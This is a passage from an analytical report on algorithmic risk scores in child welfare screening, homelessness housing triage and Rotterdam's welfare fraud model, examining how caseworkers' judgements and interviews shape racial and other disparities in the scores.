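The screeners' departures from the score cut the racial gap by more than half, only partly because they investigated fewer families. If they had followed the tool alone, they would have investigated Black children 1.36 times as often as white children. They actually did so 1.16 times as often.

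When the researchers asked screeners how they had reduced racial disparities, a few said they had deliberately tried to. Most thought it was a side effect of considering each family's situation, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, an account by one of the researchers. They thought the tool scored families too high for having a long history with public agencies. As one put it, a poor family on welfare is "gonna score higher than a comparable family who has private insurance". Screeners used old records to understand the present allegation, and might ignore a prison sentence from ten years ago. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers had already told the screeners about the result, so some may have been fitting an explanation to it.

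It is less clear whether the screeners' decisions were more accurate. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and the screeners 46.5%. After the county supplied corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the screeners, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which was more accurate. Accuracy here also meant correctly predicting the outcomes that the tool forecasts, but the screeners were trying to decide which children needed help now.

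A software fault provided another test when some database queries temporarily returned zeros in error, so the tool showed screeners the wrong scores for certain families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher for investigation, and about 30% of the others. Investigators, who did not see the scores, then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest, so the screeners had evidently noticed real signs of risk that the displayed scores missed.

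Caseworkers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the cases in which the tool made investigation the default, and 57% of those in which it did so by mistake. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from closing these cases.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners caught errors because they could still hear the allegation and look up the original records, which often contained the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. Newer staff may be less able to spot a bad score if they have always worked with the tool.

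### New studies of workers and scores

Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the "tool alone" comparison as purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. They instead compared reports from before and after its introduction, going back to 2010. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced the gap by 3.3 points, though the overall improvement partly wore off over time. Two of the three researchers built the tool, which is a reason for caution.

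The tool made screeners' decisions more racially equal, even though its advice was more unequal than their decisions had been. This seems to be because it changed how they treated families who scored 18 or more. Before the tool, screeners investigated Black families in this group about 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Once investigation became the default for both, the gap shrank by 6 percentage points, because screeners were now investigating white families whom they might previously have passed over. But Black families receive high scores more often, so following the score in every case would have widened the gap overall. Screeners offset some of this bias by not always following the score.

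In some places, workers hardly used the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. Teams with access to a score looked at it only after discussing the case. They welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range. When a score differed from their view, they usually found a reason to think it was wrong, such as an old drinking problem or a lack of recorded history. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, and both times the team became more cautious.

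Some of the teams' objections were sensible, since the tool included nothing about the current allegation. But a team that can explain away any score it dislikes can also leave its own prejudices unchallenged. The workers routinely judged who was telling the truth, trusting doctors and police officers more than young children or divorcing parents. The researchers did not test whether race affected those judgements. They also made their recordings soon after the tool was introduced, and the workers knew they were being watched.

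Haim and Vaithianathan examined about 130,000 observations from a large western county where teams could see scores only in the morning, not in the afternoon, because of a technical limit. Access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect faded. The records did not distinguish morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived, so the researchers could not properly check whether the two groups had been alike.

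*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. In this randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, teams had access to a score for a randomly chosen group of reported families. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated no more families overall and did not simply follow the scores. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children less often, without a detectable increase in harm, but this finding is much less certain because only 4% of the sample was Black. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams with a score didn't have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

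### Discretion before and after the score

WARM and the Allegheny tool give workers discretion at different stages. A WARM caseworker judges how cooperative a mother is, and that judgment becomes part of the data. An Allegheny screener cannot change the data during a call but can decide how to respond to the score.

The second kind of discretion is much easier to check because the county keeps both the score and the decision. Researchers can count every override and compare the overrides for Black and white families. They could even work out what the score should have been in the software fault, but nobody can recalculate the correct cooperation rating for a mother whom one caseworker met years ago.

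An override also works best when the person making it knows something the score leaves out. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account and the original records. A WARM caseworker who reviews a score based on their own ratings has no such independent check, much like the Spanish police officers who rarely changed a risk level calculated from their own answers. A different reviewer would help, but one who sees only a 4 for cooperation cannot tell whether the mother hid an injured child or was just afraid of the caseworker.

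Prejudice can affect both kinds of discretion. Michigan's investigators had wide discretion after the initial call, and Black children fared worse as a result. Allegheny's screeners used theirs to narrow a racial gap that the tool would have widened, but before the tool was introduced they had treated high-scoring Black and white families differently. By comparing decisions with scores, an agency can find such a pattern in its overrides within months and ask staff to explain it. If the prejudice is in the ratings, that comparison may not reveal it, because the decisions will match the scores.

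## Surveys that rank homeless people for housing

American cities have far more homeless people than subsidised homes, so local agencies have to decide who is offered a home first. In 2012 the federal housing department began requiring them to use a standard assessment for this. Many chose the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a spoken survey released in 2013. KFF Health News has reported an estimate that two thirds of the country's homelessness agencies use it.

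A case manager reads out the questions, records the answers and adds up the points, as The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* explains. The adult version has 16 components worth 0 or 1, and people aged 60 or over get an extra point, so the total runs from 0 to 17. A person gets the "risk of harm" point if they say that someone has attacked them since they became homeless, or that they have threatened or tried to harm themselves or others in the past year.

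*Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data* (Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues, 2019) sets out the recommended score bands. People who score 0 to 3 get no housing help, and those who score 4 to 7 are recommended for rapid re-housing, a short-term rent subsidy. Those who score 8 or more are assessed for permanent supportive housing, a long-term subsidised home with support services. Many agencies have so few of these homes that they require a higher score.

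A high score on these surveys helps a person get housing, whereas in a criminal court it can lead to a defendant losing his freedom. Biased answers therefore do harm here when they leave needs off the form. Stereotypes also have different effects than they do in court. An assessor who assumes that a Black man takes drugs might press him until he admits it, which adds a point that helps him. If the assessor assumes that a Black woman is coping, she might lose a point because the assessor accepts her first "I'm fine".

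Small differences in how likely people's needs are to be recorded can matter a lot near a cut-off. Suppose two people each have nine needs that the survey covers, and each must score at least 8 to qualify. If each of the first person's needs has a 95% chance of being recorded, that person has a 93% chance of qualifying. The second person's chance of qualifying falls to 77% if each need has a 90% chance of being recorded.

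### How large the gaps are

Wilkey and colleagues combined records from 2014 to 2018 for the Portland and Seattle areas and Roanoke, Virginia. The Markup obtained the latest survey for each of 139,931 adults and young people in Los Angeles, taken between 2016 and 2022.

| Source | Measure | White adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkey and colleagues, 18,793 single adults | Average score | 9.16 | 8.71 (all people of colour) |
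| Wilkey and colleagues, same adults | Scored 8 or more | 63.4% | 57.9% (all people of colour) |
| The Markup, Los Angeles | Scored 12 or more | 32% | 28% (Latino), 26% (Black) |

The first two rows don't show the large differences among people of colour. Native American adults averaged 10.83, well above white adults. Black adults averaged 8.39, which was 0.77 points below white adults, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the combined data on families, Wilkey and colleagues found no significant racial difference in the chance of a high score.

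The paper also describes people of colour as "32% less likely" than white people to get a high score, which misreads its odds ratio of 0.76. That ratio means their odds were 24% lower, and based on the shares in the table, they were only about 9% less likely to get a high score.

The racial gap in scores in Los Angeles shrank only slightly when The Markup adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. Courtney Cronley, a social work researcher, found that white women scored higher than Black women who reported similar trauma. This is a closer comparison than one between raw averages, but the trauma is self-reported too. If Black women disclose less, those who report the same amount as white women may have suffered more.

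A lower average score alone is not evidence of bias. Black people make up 9% of Los Angeles residents but 30% of homeless people there. If discrimination makes people homeless even though they are well enough to keep a home, Black homeless people may really have fewer illnesses and addictions on average than white homeless people. The survey would then record their health correctly, and the dispute would be about whether health should count so much.

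Comparing scores with what happens to people afterwards is a better test. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (Rice, Milburn and colleagues, 2023) linked Los Angeles scores to county records of jail, hospital admissions, psychiatric holds and deaths. Black and Latino people generally scored lower than white people even when they were more likely to suffer one of these events later. This is much stronger evidence that the survey underrates their needs, but it is imperfect because police decide whom to jail, and heavier policing of Black people would make the survey look more biased against them than it is.

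The survey also predicted these events little better than a random guess. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024) describes a similar result from Allegheny County's 2018 analysis, in which scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

It is less clear whether the gaps keep Black people from getting homes. Over 33% of Los Angeles adults who scored 17 had been matched to a permanent home and were waiting to move in, compared with under 9% of those who scored 11. But a spokesman for the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority told The Markup that researchers had not found the racial effects in actual placements. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) cites a 2018 report by the authority in which Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes and Latino people slightly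 under-represented. The Markup could not test the spokesman's claim, partly because people who found a home by themselves can be recorded as housed in the authority's data.

### Questions that miss some people's needs

One possible cause is that the survey asks about the troubles white homeless people tend to have. Wilkey and colleagues found racial differences on 11 of the 16 components. White people were more likely to score a point on eight, including substance use, mental health and emergency services. People of colour were more likely to score one on the other three, which covered where they slept, what they did all day and whether they could look after themselves.

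The question about medicines is an example of a design fault. Interviewers ask whether people are failing to take something a doctor told them to take, or are misusing or selling it. Someone who has never managed to see a doctor has no prescription, so they answer "no" and get no point, although an untreated illness may be the more serious need. Better interviewing would not help, because "no" is the correct answer.

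Another component covers whether a broken or abusive relationship, or an eviction that family or friends caused, led to the person's homelessness. Wilkey and colleagues suggest that Black people may be less inclined to blame relatives who face the same discrimination. That is plausible, but their data showed no significant racial difference on this component or four others.

The largest gap among adults in Los Angeles was on substance use, where 35% of white adults and 24% of Black adults received the point. People receive it if they have lost a place to stay because of drinking or drug use, or if their use would make it hard to keep one. The percentages don't show whether fewer Black adults had this problem, more of them kept quiet about it, or assessors accepted a "no" from them more readily.

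Wilkey and colleagues conclude that the tool itself plays a role, beyond any bias in assessors or self-reports, because the pattern recurred across communities. But distrust and assessors' habits could also recur across communities, so the conclusion does not follow. They acknowledge that they had no data on assessors' backgrounds, training or rapport with clients, and The Markup did not know who had conducted each survey. Both analyses show that groups score differently, but neither shows how much of the difference each cause explains.

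### What people do not tell the assessor

The survey requires people to tell an official, often a stranger, about drug use, mental illness and perhaps selling their medication. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of homelessness staff in Toronto and reviews earlier research on why clients hold back. Many clients distrust staff because they have met apathy or disrespect from workers, or have stayed in unsafe shelters and been let down repeatedly. Long, intrusive questions make them even less willing to talk.

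Some people have also learned that being honest about their problems can hurt their chances of getting help. Wilkey and colleagues quote an assessor in Minnesota who said that agencies used to tell people, in effect, not to have any problems if they wanted a place in a programme. Now the same agencies ask them to be "super honest", and anyone who still follows the old advice will lose points.

Distrust creates a racial gap only if it is stronger in some groups, or if it affects questions that matter more for them. In the survey answers, people of colour were less likely than white people to get the point for legal problems, which is surprising given how heavily American police patrol many of their neighbourhoods. But they were more likely to get the point for difficulty with washing, finding a toilet and getting food, which is embarrassing to admit but unlikely to lead to arrest. This pattern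 would be expected if people of colour feared the authorities more, though the answers alone cannot rule out real differences between the groups.

*Racial and gender bias in self-reported needs when using a homelessness triaging tool* (Kithulgoda, Vaithianathan and Parsell, 2024) compared clients' survey answers with administrative records. Black women were more likely than non-Black men of the same age group to leave out a psychiatric hospital stay or time in jail or prison. Black clients overall also under-reported psychiatric stays more often. The study found no significant link between race and under-reporting of emergency room visits or mental health crisis services.

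This is unusually close to comparing X, the truth, with X′, what the form contains, in the earlier equations. It shows that part of the difference arises as the facts are put on the form, which comparing scores cannot show. But it does not show who was responsible. A woman may have hidden a hospital stay, misunderstood the question, or mentioned the stay to an assessor who did not count it. Records also cover only some needs, and they omit people who were ill but never got treatment.

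In Los Angeles, white adults got the point for emergency services 7 percentage points more often than Black adults. If people there report their emergency room visits as they did in this study, under-reporting probably does not explain that gap, and differences in how often people use or can reach emergency care are a more likely cause. Under-reporting is a better explanation for part of the 7-point gap in mental health.

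Trust depends on the assessor as well as the interviewee. When Rice and colleagues surveyed 45 Los Angeles providers in 2020, 52% named clients' trust as a serious challenge and 27% named a difference in race between staff and clients. Of the respondents, 6% were Black. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, but it suggests that Black clients in Los Angeles are often interviewed by someone of another race.

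### Explaining, probing and coaching

Assessors can also change the answers by what they do before and during the survey. *Playing God* (Koumoundouros, Petry and colleagues, 2025) reports 2021 interviews with 20 Los Angeles staff, who described considerable discretion over where, when and whom to assess. The staff also had to decide how to explain the survey's purpose, whether to tell clients their scores, and how to make sure a score matched the vulnerability they saw.

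How the survey is explained matters because clients who don't know that a "yes" can help them have little reason to volunteer one. One client told the Los Angeles researchers about taking the survey at intake without realising it was an assessment. Timing also matters. A provider pointed out that people who have just moved into a new place may still be in shock and suppress details to cope.

Some staff prepare clients for the survey. One provider said that when the agency is discussing how to help a client "increase their housing score", the provider tells the client roughly what the questions will be a week or two beforehand, so that the client can prepare answers. Moon and colleagues cite research in which workers sometimes reassessed clients whose scores did not match the workers' own view, to justify a particular service.

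This coaching may well make a form more accurate, since people need time to decide what to disclose, but only some clients get it. If case managers do more for people they find easy to talk to, they could create a racial gap even if they treat no one harshly. Reassessment would have the same effect, and The Markup's data would not show it, because they contain only each person's latest score and do not mark repeat surveys.

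The interviews show that staff have this discretion, but not that they use it differently for different groups. Rice and colleagues had planned to watch live assessments, but the pandemic prevented it, so they could not compare what clients said with the completed forms, as researchers did with the police in Britain.

The Markup's data suggests that the cut-off itself influences some answers. The number of adults jumps between scores of 7 and 8, and 8 is the score at which the form calls for an assessment for permanent supportive housing. The Markup pointed to that rule as a possible lead but did not pursue it. Adding up 16 separate points should not produce a jump at 8, so the most likely explanation is that some assessors recorded an extra "yes" to reach 8, or that some clients who knew the rule gave one. The Markup has published a cleaned version of the data, so it would be easy to compare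 the size of the jump for Black and white adults and test whether the extra point goes to everyone equally.

The Markup recalculated the adult totals from the recorded answers and found that only 1.2% differed from the totals on file, so case managers' arithmetic is not the problem.

### Whether different assessors get the same score

The best evidence on scoring consistency comes from Utah, where agencies use the VI-SPDAT, a longer version called the SPDAT, and family versions of both. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025) summarises a study of 28,825 people assessed there between 2014 and 2022. Scores on all four surveys were more consistent when the same assessor repeated the assessment than when a different one did. The short surveys were less consistent than the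 long ones, whose assessors get more training.

This could be an assessor effect like the one researchers measured in an English police force, but an assessor who knows the client may also remember the earlier answers and repeat them, errors included. Or a person may see a new assessor because something has changed, such as a move to another town. Consistency fell with time whether or not the assessor changed, most sharply when six months to a year had passed, and some of that fall must reflect real changes in people's lives. A study could better isolate the assessor's effect by having two assessors interview the same person within a few days. Probation researchers in the Netherlands did this with interviews within about a month of each other.

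The consistency results do not compare racial groups, but *Chronically Inaccurate* (Rehn, 2026) does. It used 57,767 records from the same Utah database to test whether survey items worked differently for different groups. People of colour, men, older adults and veterans scored lower than their counterparts. People of colour who received no housing help also had one of the highest rates of return to shelters, so their low scores do not seem to reflect low need.

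That agrees with the Los Angeles results but doesn't establish the cause. The returns to shelters could also result from landlords turning away Black tenants, who would then be back in a shelter sooner. Those tenants could answer every question about health and drugs truthfully without the survey recording the reason.

### A replacement with a similar gap

OrgCode, the consultancy that helped create the VI-SPDAT, announced in December 2020 that agencies should phase it out. According to Rice and colleagues, one reason was that agencies were not following OrgCode's intentions for how the survey should be used, including who should give it and when.

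Some agencies switched to the Housing Prioritization Tool. In *Examining Housing Prioritization Scores through an Intersectional and Critical Race Theory Framework*, Fackler, Joseph-McCatty and colleagues (2026) analysed the tool's scores in a Midwestern city from November 2022 to February 2024. White people averaged 25.85 and Black people 21.01. Black women fared worst, averaging 9.5 points less than white men.

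When the researchers controlled for other variables, the effect of race was only 1.3 points. They report this as significant at the 0.001 level, but their test statistic of 2.35 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, so the evidence for a remaining gap is weaker than reported. If the controls include health problems that the same staff recorded in the same interviews, adjusting for them could remove input bias from the estimate along with real differences, as adjusting for caseworkers' risk ratings could in Texas.

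Men scored higher than women on this tool but lower than women on the SPDAT surveys in Utah. Although the places and methods also differ, the reversal is probably partly due to differences in the tools' questions. The study did not examine the assessors, so it cannot show whether they contributed to the racial gap.

### The Los Angeles redesign

Los Angeles tried to change both the questions and the interview. Rice, a professor at the University of Southern California, led the project from 2020 to 2023 with colleagues there and at UCLA. They worked with an advisory board of about 20 people, most of whom had been homeless.

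The data scientists reduced the survey from 35 questions to 19, choosing and weighting them to predict the county's records of jail, hospital admissions, psychiatric holds and death. The board then reworded most of the 19 to make them clearer and less likely to cause shame or distress, voting on alternatives and trying them out in role-plays.

The new instructions cover much of the discretion that staff had described. Case managers should not give the survey at a first meeting, and should find a private place if they can. They should read the questions word for word until they are comfortable enough to make small changes. They should also ask whether the client would prefer a different assessor, and offer a break after difficult questions.

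These instructions give case managers less discretion over how to word the questions but leave them more over when to ask them, a shift like the one Eubanks described in child protection. A case manager has to judge when a client is ready, and a client who is hard to find again may wait a long time for a score.

Rice and colleagues report that the new scoring raised a measure of accuracy by 11%. By their measure, bias fell from 5.9% to 0.7% against Black clients and from 3.2% to 0.2% against Latino clients. The new scoring used the old answers, so these results show that better weights could offset most of the measured bias, but not that the answers were accurate.

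The team expects people to be more forthcoming under the new practices. If they are, weights fitted to the old answers may no longer suit the new ones. Rice and colleagues recommend checking the data regularly, which seems essential here.

The pilot involved 18 case managers at nine agencies and a few dozen clients, who were comfortable with the new wording and process. The case managers especially liked the check-ins and not having to give the survey at the first meeting. But clients can be comfortable with a survey and still withhold information, and the pilot was too small to measure a racial gap of a few percentage points.

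Rice and colleagues also advised against setting a minimum score for housing eligibility, because average scores can differ between groups even when the tool is unbiased. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that the homeless authority had stopped using VI-SPDAT scores to rank people strictly and instead used them as one factor in eligibility. A single point therefore matters less to a person's place in the queue, but it may still matter a great deal to someone just short of the eligibility line.

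The redesigned survey is in use for adults in 2026 as the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) advertised three day-long sessions for staff in April and describes the 19-item tool as the replacement for the adult VI-SPDAT. In October the regional homelessness body voted to transfer control of the system that matches people to housing, and its database, from the homeless authority to the county, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead* (2026).

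The county will therefore have the records to test whether the new interviews work. It could check answers from before and after the switch against hospital and jail records, separately for Black and white clients. If Black clients now leave out fewer psychiatric stays, the old survey was missing needs that a better interview can find. To tell whether the wording or the extra time made the difference, the county would have to introduce the two changes separately, for instance by letting some agencies use the new questions at a first meeting.

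## Caseworkers' notes in Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

The police officers, probation officers and case managers in the earlier cases knew they were filling in a risk form. In the Dutch city of Rotterdam, caseworkers wrote notes about welfare recipients while helping them find work, and the city then used the notes to help decide whom to investigate. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would go into a risk model.

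Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them using a machine-learning model that the consulting firm Accenture helped build. The model turned 315 inputs into a score from 0 to 1, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores each year. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had a home visit, in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that hundreds of people lost their benefits after the model flagged them.

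Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries to find out how such systems work. Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). After nearly two years of requests and negotiation, the city also handed over the trained model. It refused to release the training data but sent charts of each variable, and the journalists found the underlying records of 12,707 people in the chart file's source code. The records had no names and did not show who had broken the rules.

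### How a remark became a number

Of the model's 315 inputs, 54 came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. *The Mathematical Validation of AI* (Versluis, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, lists the variables. Some record whether a caseworker had commented on a person's attitude, motivation, perseverance or grooming. Others are counts for skills such as convincing people or coping with setbacks. The model also used the caseworker's estimate of how long the person would take to find work.

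The meaning of some of these inputs is unclear. Versluis explains the count for analytical skill as the number of times a caseworker marked the person as competent, but *rotterdam risk scores*, which describes an interactive version of the model, labels the same input "lacks skill".

The city's software checked only whether a caseworker's comment field contained any text, so the model never received the words. The software would have recorded a 1 for both "shows no desire to achieve results" and "shows desire to achieve results", and a 0 for an empty field.

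The model had 500 decision trees, each sorting people by up to nine questions about their records. One tree, for example, checked whether a person had become a parent before age 17.5 and had lived at the same address for less than 4,550 days. Each tree gave the person a small number, and the model combined all 500 numbers into the score. Where a tree checked for a remark, a 1 sent the person down one branch and a 0 down the other. The remark's effect depended on the person's other answers, so the same remark could raise one person's score and lower another's.

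When Lighthouse Reports tested the model on an invented migrant, his risk score rose slightly if there was no remark on his attitude. Its statement that a comment about low self-esteem became "grounds for suspicion" is therefore too simple.

In an invented example, caseworkers write remarks about 100 people. They praise 50, of whom 10% have broken a rule, and criticise 50, of whom 30% have. Overall, 20% of people with remarks have broken a rule, compared with 15% of people without. A model that used only the presence of a remark would therefore give a woman whom her caseworker praised a risk of 20%, but 15% if the caseworker had written nothing. If caseworkers praised 80 of the 100 and criticised 20, with the same rates of rule-breaking in each group, the average for people with remarks would fall to 14%, so even criticism would lower a person's estimated risk.

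In both versions, the score depends on whether the caseworker writes a remark, regardless of her opinion of the client. She might write one because the client seems dishonest, because the meeting ran long, or because she writes one about everybody. By contrast, a rating of a parent's cooperation in child protection at least records whether the caseworker's opinion was good or bad.

The model also used the number of words in the caseworker's notes, with one cut-off at 170.5. Two caseworkers with the same opinion of the same man could therefore send him down different branches of the model if one wrote 150 words and the other 200. The count could also change if software wrote the notes.

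Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers were less likely to fill in comment fields, such as the one on attitude, for people with weak Dutch. The cause could be prejudice or a language barrier that left the caseworker with little to write about. In either case, an empty field could partly reflect where a person came from.

### Changing one attribute at a time

According to Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology*, the journalists tested the model by running two copies of the training data through it, with everyone's sex changed to male in one and female in the other and everything else left the same. They did the same for other attributes, and also compared the real records of people who had each attribute with those of people who did not. They counted a score as high risk if it would have been in the top 10% of scores for the original training data.

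| Attribute | Comparing real records | Changing only that attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's | Women's average was almost 0.02 higher, and the model flagged them 1.25 times as often |
| Dutch language requirement | The model flagged people who had not met it almost twice as often | It flagged them more than 1.5 times as often |
| Parenthood | The model flagged parents at almost 1.7 times the overall rate | It flagged parents of one child at 1.09 times the overall rate |

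The model used about 20 variables related to language. When the journalists changed them together, it flagged people with poor Dutch about 2.2 times as often as people with good Dutch. The inputs did not include race or place of birth, so this is the strongest evidence of a difference by ethnic background. Parenthood had a much smaller effect by itself, so most of the gap between parents and other people came from factors that often accompany having children, such as a past relationship.

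The journalists also placed invented people on a simulated list of 30,000, where anyone above position 27,000 was likely to face an investigation. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was at position 16,815. Making him a migrant who spoke Arabic and not Dutch moved him up 3,396 places. Giving him flatmates and a home in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moved him up another 5,245, to 25,456, which was still below 27,000. If his caseworker also doubted that he would find a job, he moved up 3,290 more places, to 28,746.

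This is the clearest published example of a caseworker's impression determining whether someone would probably be investigated. How much each change moves the score depends partly on the order of the changes. The caseworker's doubts could be reasonable, since people who speak little Dutch may well take longer to find work, but taking longer to find work is not fraud.

The journalists' other main example, an imagined single mother named Sara, is less useful for this purpose. Her caseworker had written that her clothing, make-up or hairstyle was unsuitable for a job application, but her sex, children, past relationship and trouble paying bills were enough to move her to 28,717 without that remark.

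### Separating the design from the impressions

Several of the model's faults clearly came from its design. The builders chose to include sex, age and language, and to reduce caseworkers' remarks to a 1 or a 0. Their training data was also unrepresentative of welfare recipients. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample, because the city had chosen many of them through anonymous tips and checks on particular groups. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Youth nevertheless raised scores more than any other characteristic the journalists tested.

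The outcome the model predicted was also too broad, because it included both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud. Rotterdam itself says that many violations happen when recipients fail to report small changes through a process that many of them don't understand. People with poor Dutch probably make more of these mistakes, so a model trained on this outcome could associate poor Dutch with "fraud" even if nobody had meant to cheat.

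The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If this means that the people it selected were 50% more likely to have broken a rule, about 32 of every 100 had done so, compared with 21 of every 100 chosen at random. The other 68 would have faced an investigation despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", which seems a little harsh if it did perform 50% better than chance.

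Caseworkers' contribution is much harder to measure. When the journalists changed a man to a woman in the data, they kept every remark, skill count and job estimate that a caseworker had recorded about him. If caseworkers write differently about women, this test misses it. The comparison of real records includes any such difference, but can't separate it from differences between men's and women's lives.

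Someone with the model could give everybody the same values on all 54 subjective inputs and measure how much the gaps between groups shrink. This would show how much caseworkers' impressions contributed to the gaps, but not whether those impressions were prejudiced. They would also have to decide what counts as an impression, since even the number of days with financial problems depends on when somebody records the problem.

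Versluis retrained similar models on synthetic data with fewer variables, in one case removing all the yes/no inputs, including the remark flags. Some vulnerable groups became less over-represented among the high scores, but others became more so. This result is weak evidence about remarks, because Versluis removed many other inputs at the same time and the data contained no real fraud outcomes.

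The published analysis also cannot show whether the groups with higher scores broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the investigation results. It establishes that the model scored people differently because of their recorded sex and language, but not that caseworkers treated them differently.

### The auditors' warnings and the city's defence

Rotterdam's court of audit had warned about the model before the journalists got access to it. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, published in 2021, found that low literacy could act as a proxy for other characteristics and bias the results. Nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and recipients could not find out what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations.

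Richard Moti, the alderman responsible for welfare, nevertheless insisted that year that there was "no bias in both the input and output". Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, reproduce part of a list Moti published. It shows that the city dropped sex, several health variables and language requirements but kept age and number of children. They argue that officials could have spotted the bias before launch by examining the choice of variables. That is probably true of sex and language. But the list gives only each variable's importance, not whether it raised or lowered scores, so it would not have revealed the odd effects of caseworkers' remarks.

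The city's main defence was that people made the decisions. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, says the model only helped choose whom to invite for an interview, and an employee always decided whether the benefits were lawful. Gemeente Rotterdam (2023) told councillors that the interview was a periodic conversation, not a fraud investigation. Yet the city had named the project "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (welfare fraud analytics). Even if the employee decided fairly, a bad score could already have put someone through a stressful investigation.

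The register also wrongly describes the model as not using information such as age or health status. Age was the model's most important variable, and another input was the number of days for which people had physical or psychological problems.

An independent commission convened by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, advised against using caseworkers' impressions of traits such as assertiveness or professional appearance, because even a standard procedure cannot make these judgements fully objective (El Aazani, Dechesne et al., 2023, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*). It also advised against using free-text notes, since coding them as "present" or "absent" loses their content. It would still allow cities to use missed appointments, which leave officials less to interpret.

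Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, and the register lists it as out of use since early 2022. When Lighthouse Reports presented its results, the city accepted the overall findings of bias and confirmed that its own tests had found much the same. The city had hoped to build a better model but stopped when it could not rule out bias linked to nationality or origin.

### The older fraud scorecard

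Dutch officials were scoring welfare recipients long before Rotterdam's model. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes the *fraudescorekaart*, a spreadsheet and script that more than 100 municipalities used over two decades. It raised people's risk scores for things such as driving a taxi or living in a "risk neighbourhood". A high score often led to extra checks, including unannounced home visits.

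Lighthouse Reports found that the neighbourhood indicator was based on subjective interpretation rather than statistics. If each official decided which streets were risky, two people with the same address could get different scores. A fixed list of streets would have prevented that, but the score would still have reflected the opinion of whoever wrote the list, as with a list of countries for the Basque item on foreigners. Either way, prejudice about a neighbourhood's residents could affect a person's score even if no caseworker had formed an impression of that person.

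Nobody had externally validated the scorecard's calculations. It was phased out nationally in 2020, and internal emails show that officials were worried about how it would look after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Five municipalities near Utrecht kept using the same calculations in a program with a different name, DPS-Matrix. Four municipalities agreed to stop after the journalists contacted them.

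## Replacing the interviewer with records or software

Giving assessors less to judge is one way to limit how much their impressions can distort a score. Many American courts score defendants from their records without interviewing them. Researchers in Britain have predicted repeat domestic abuse from police databases without using the victim's answers. English councils have kept the interview but begun to let software write up social workers' notes.

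### Scoring defendants without an interview

After an arrest, an American judge must decide whether to release the defendant before trial, and on what conditions. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court hearing, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offence. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed it using about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. It requires no interview, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*. The first two columns below follow *How the PSA Works*, a guide from APPR, the project that supports the tool's users. The last column, added for this report, shows whose earlier decision each factor depends on.

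| Factor | Estimates it affects | Earlier decision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | New arrest; also violent arrest if the charge is violent and the person is 20 or younger | None |
| Current violent offence | Violent arrest | The police officer's choice of charge |
| Another charge pending | All three | Police and prosecutors |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | All three | Police, prosecutors and a court |
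| Prior felony conviction | All three | Police, prosecutors and a court |
| Prior violent conviction | New arrest, violent arrest | Police, prosecutors and a court |
| Missed hearing in the past two years | Missed hearing, new arrest | The court that recorded it |
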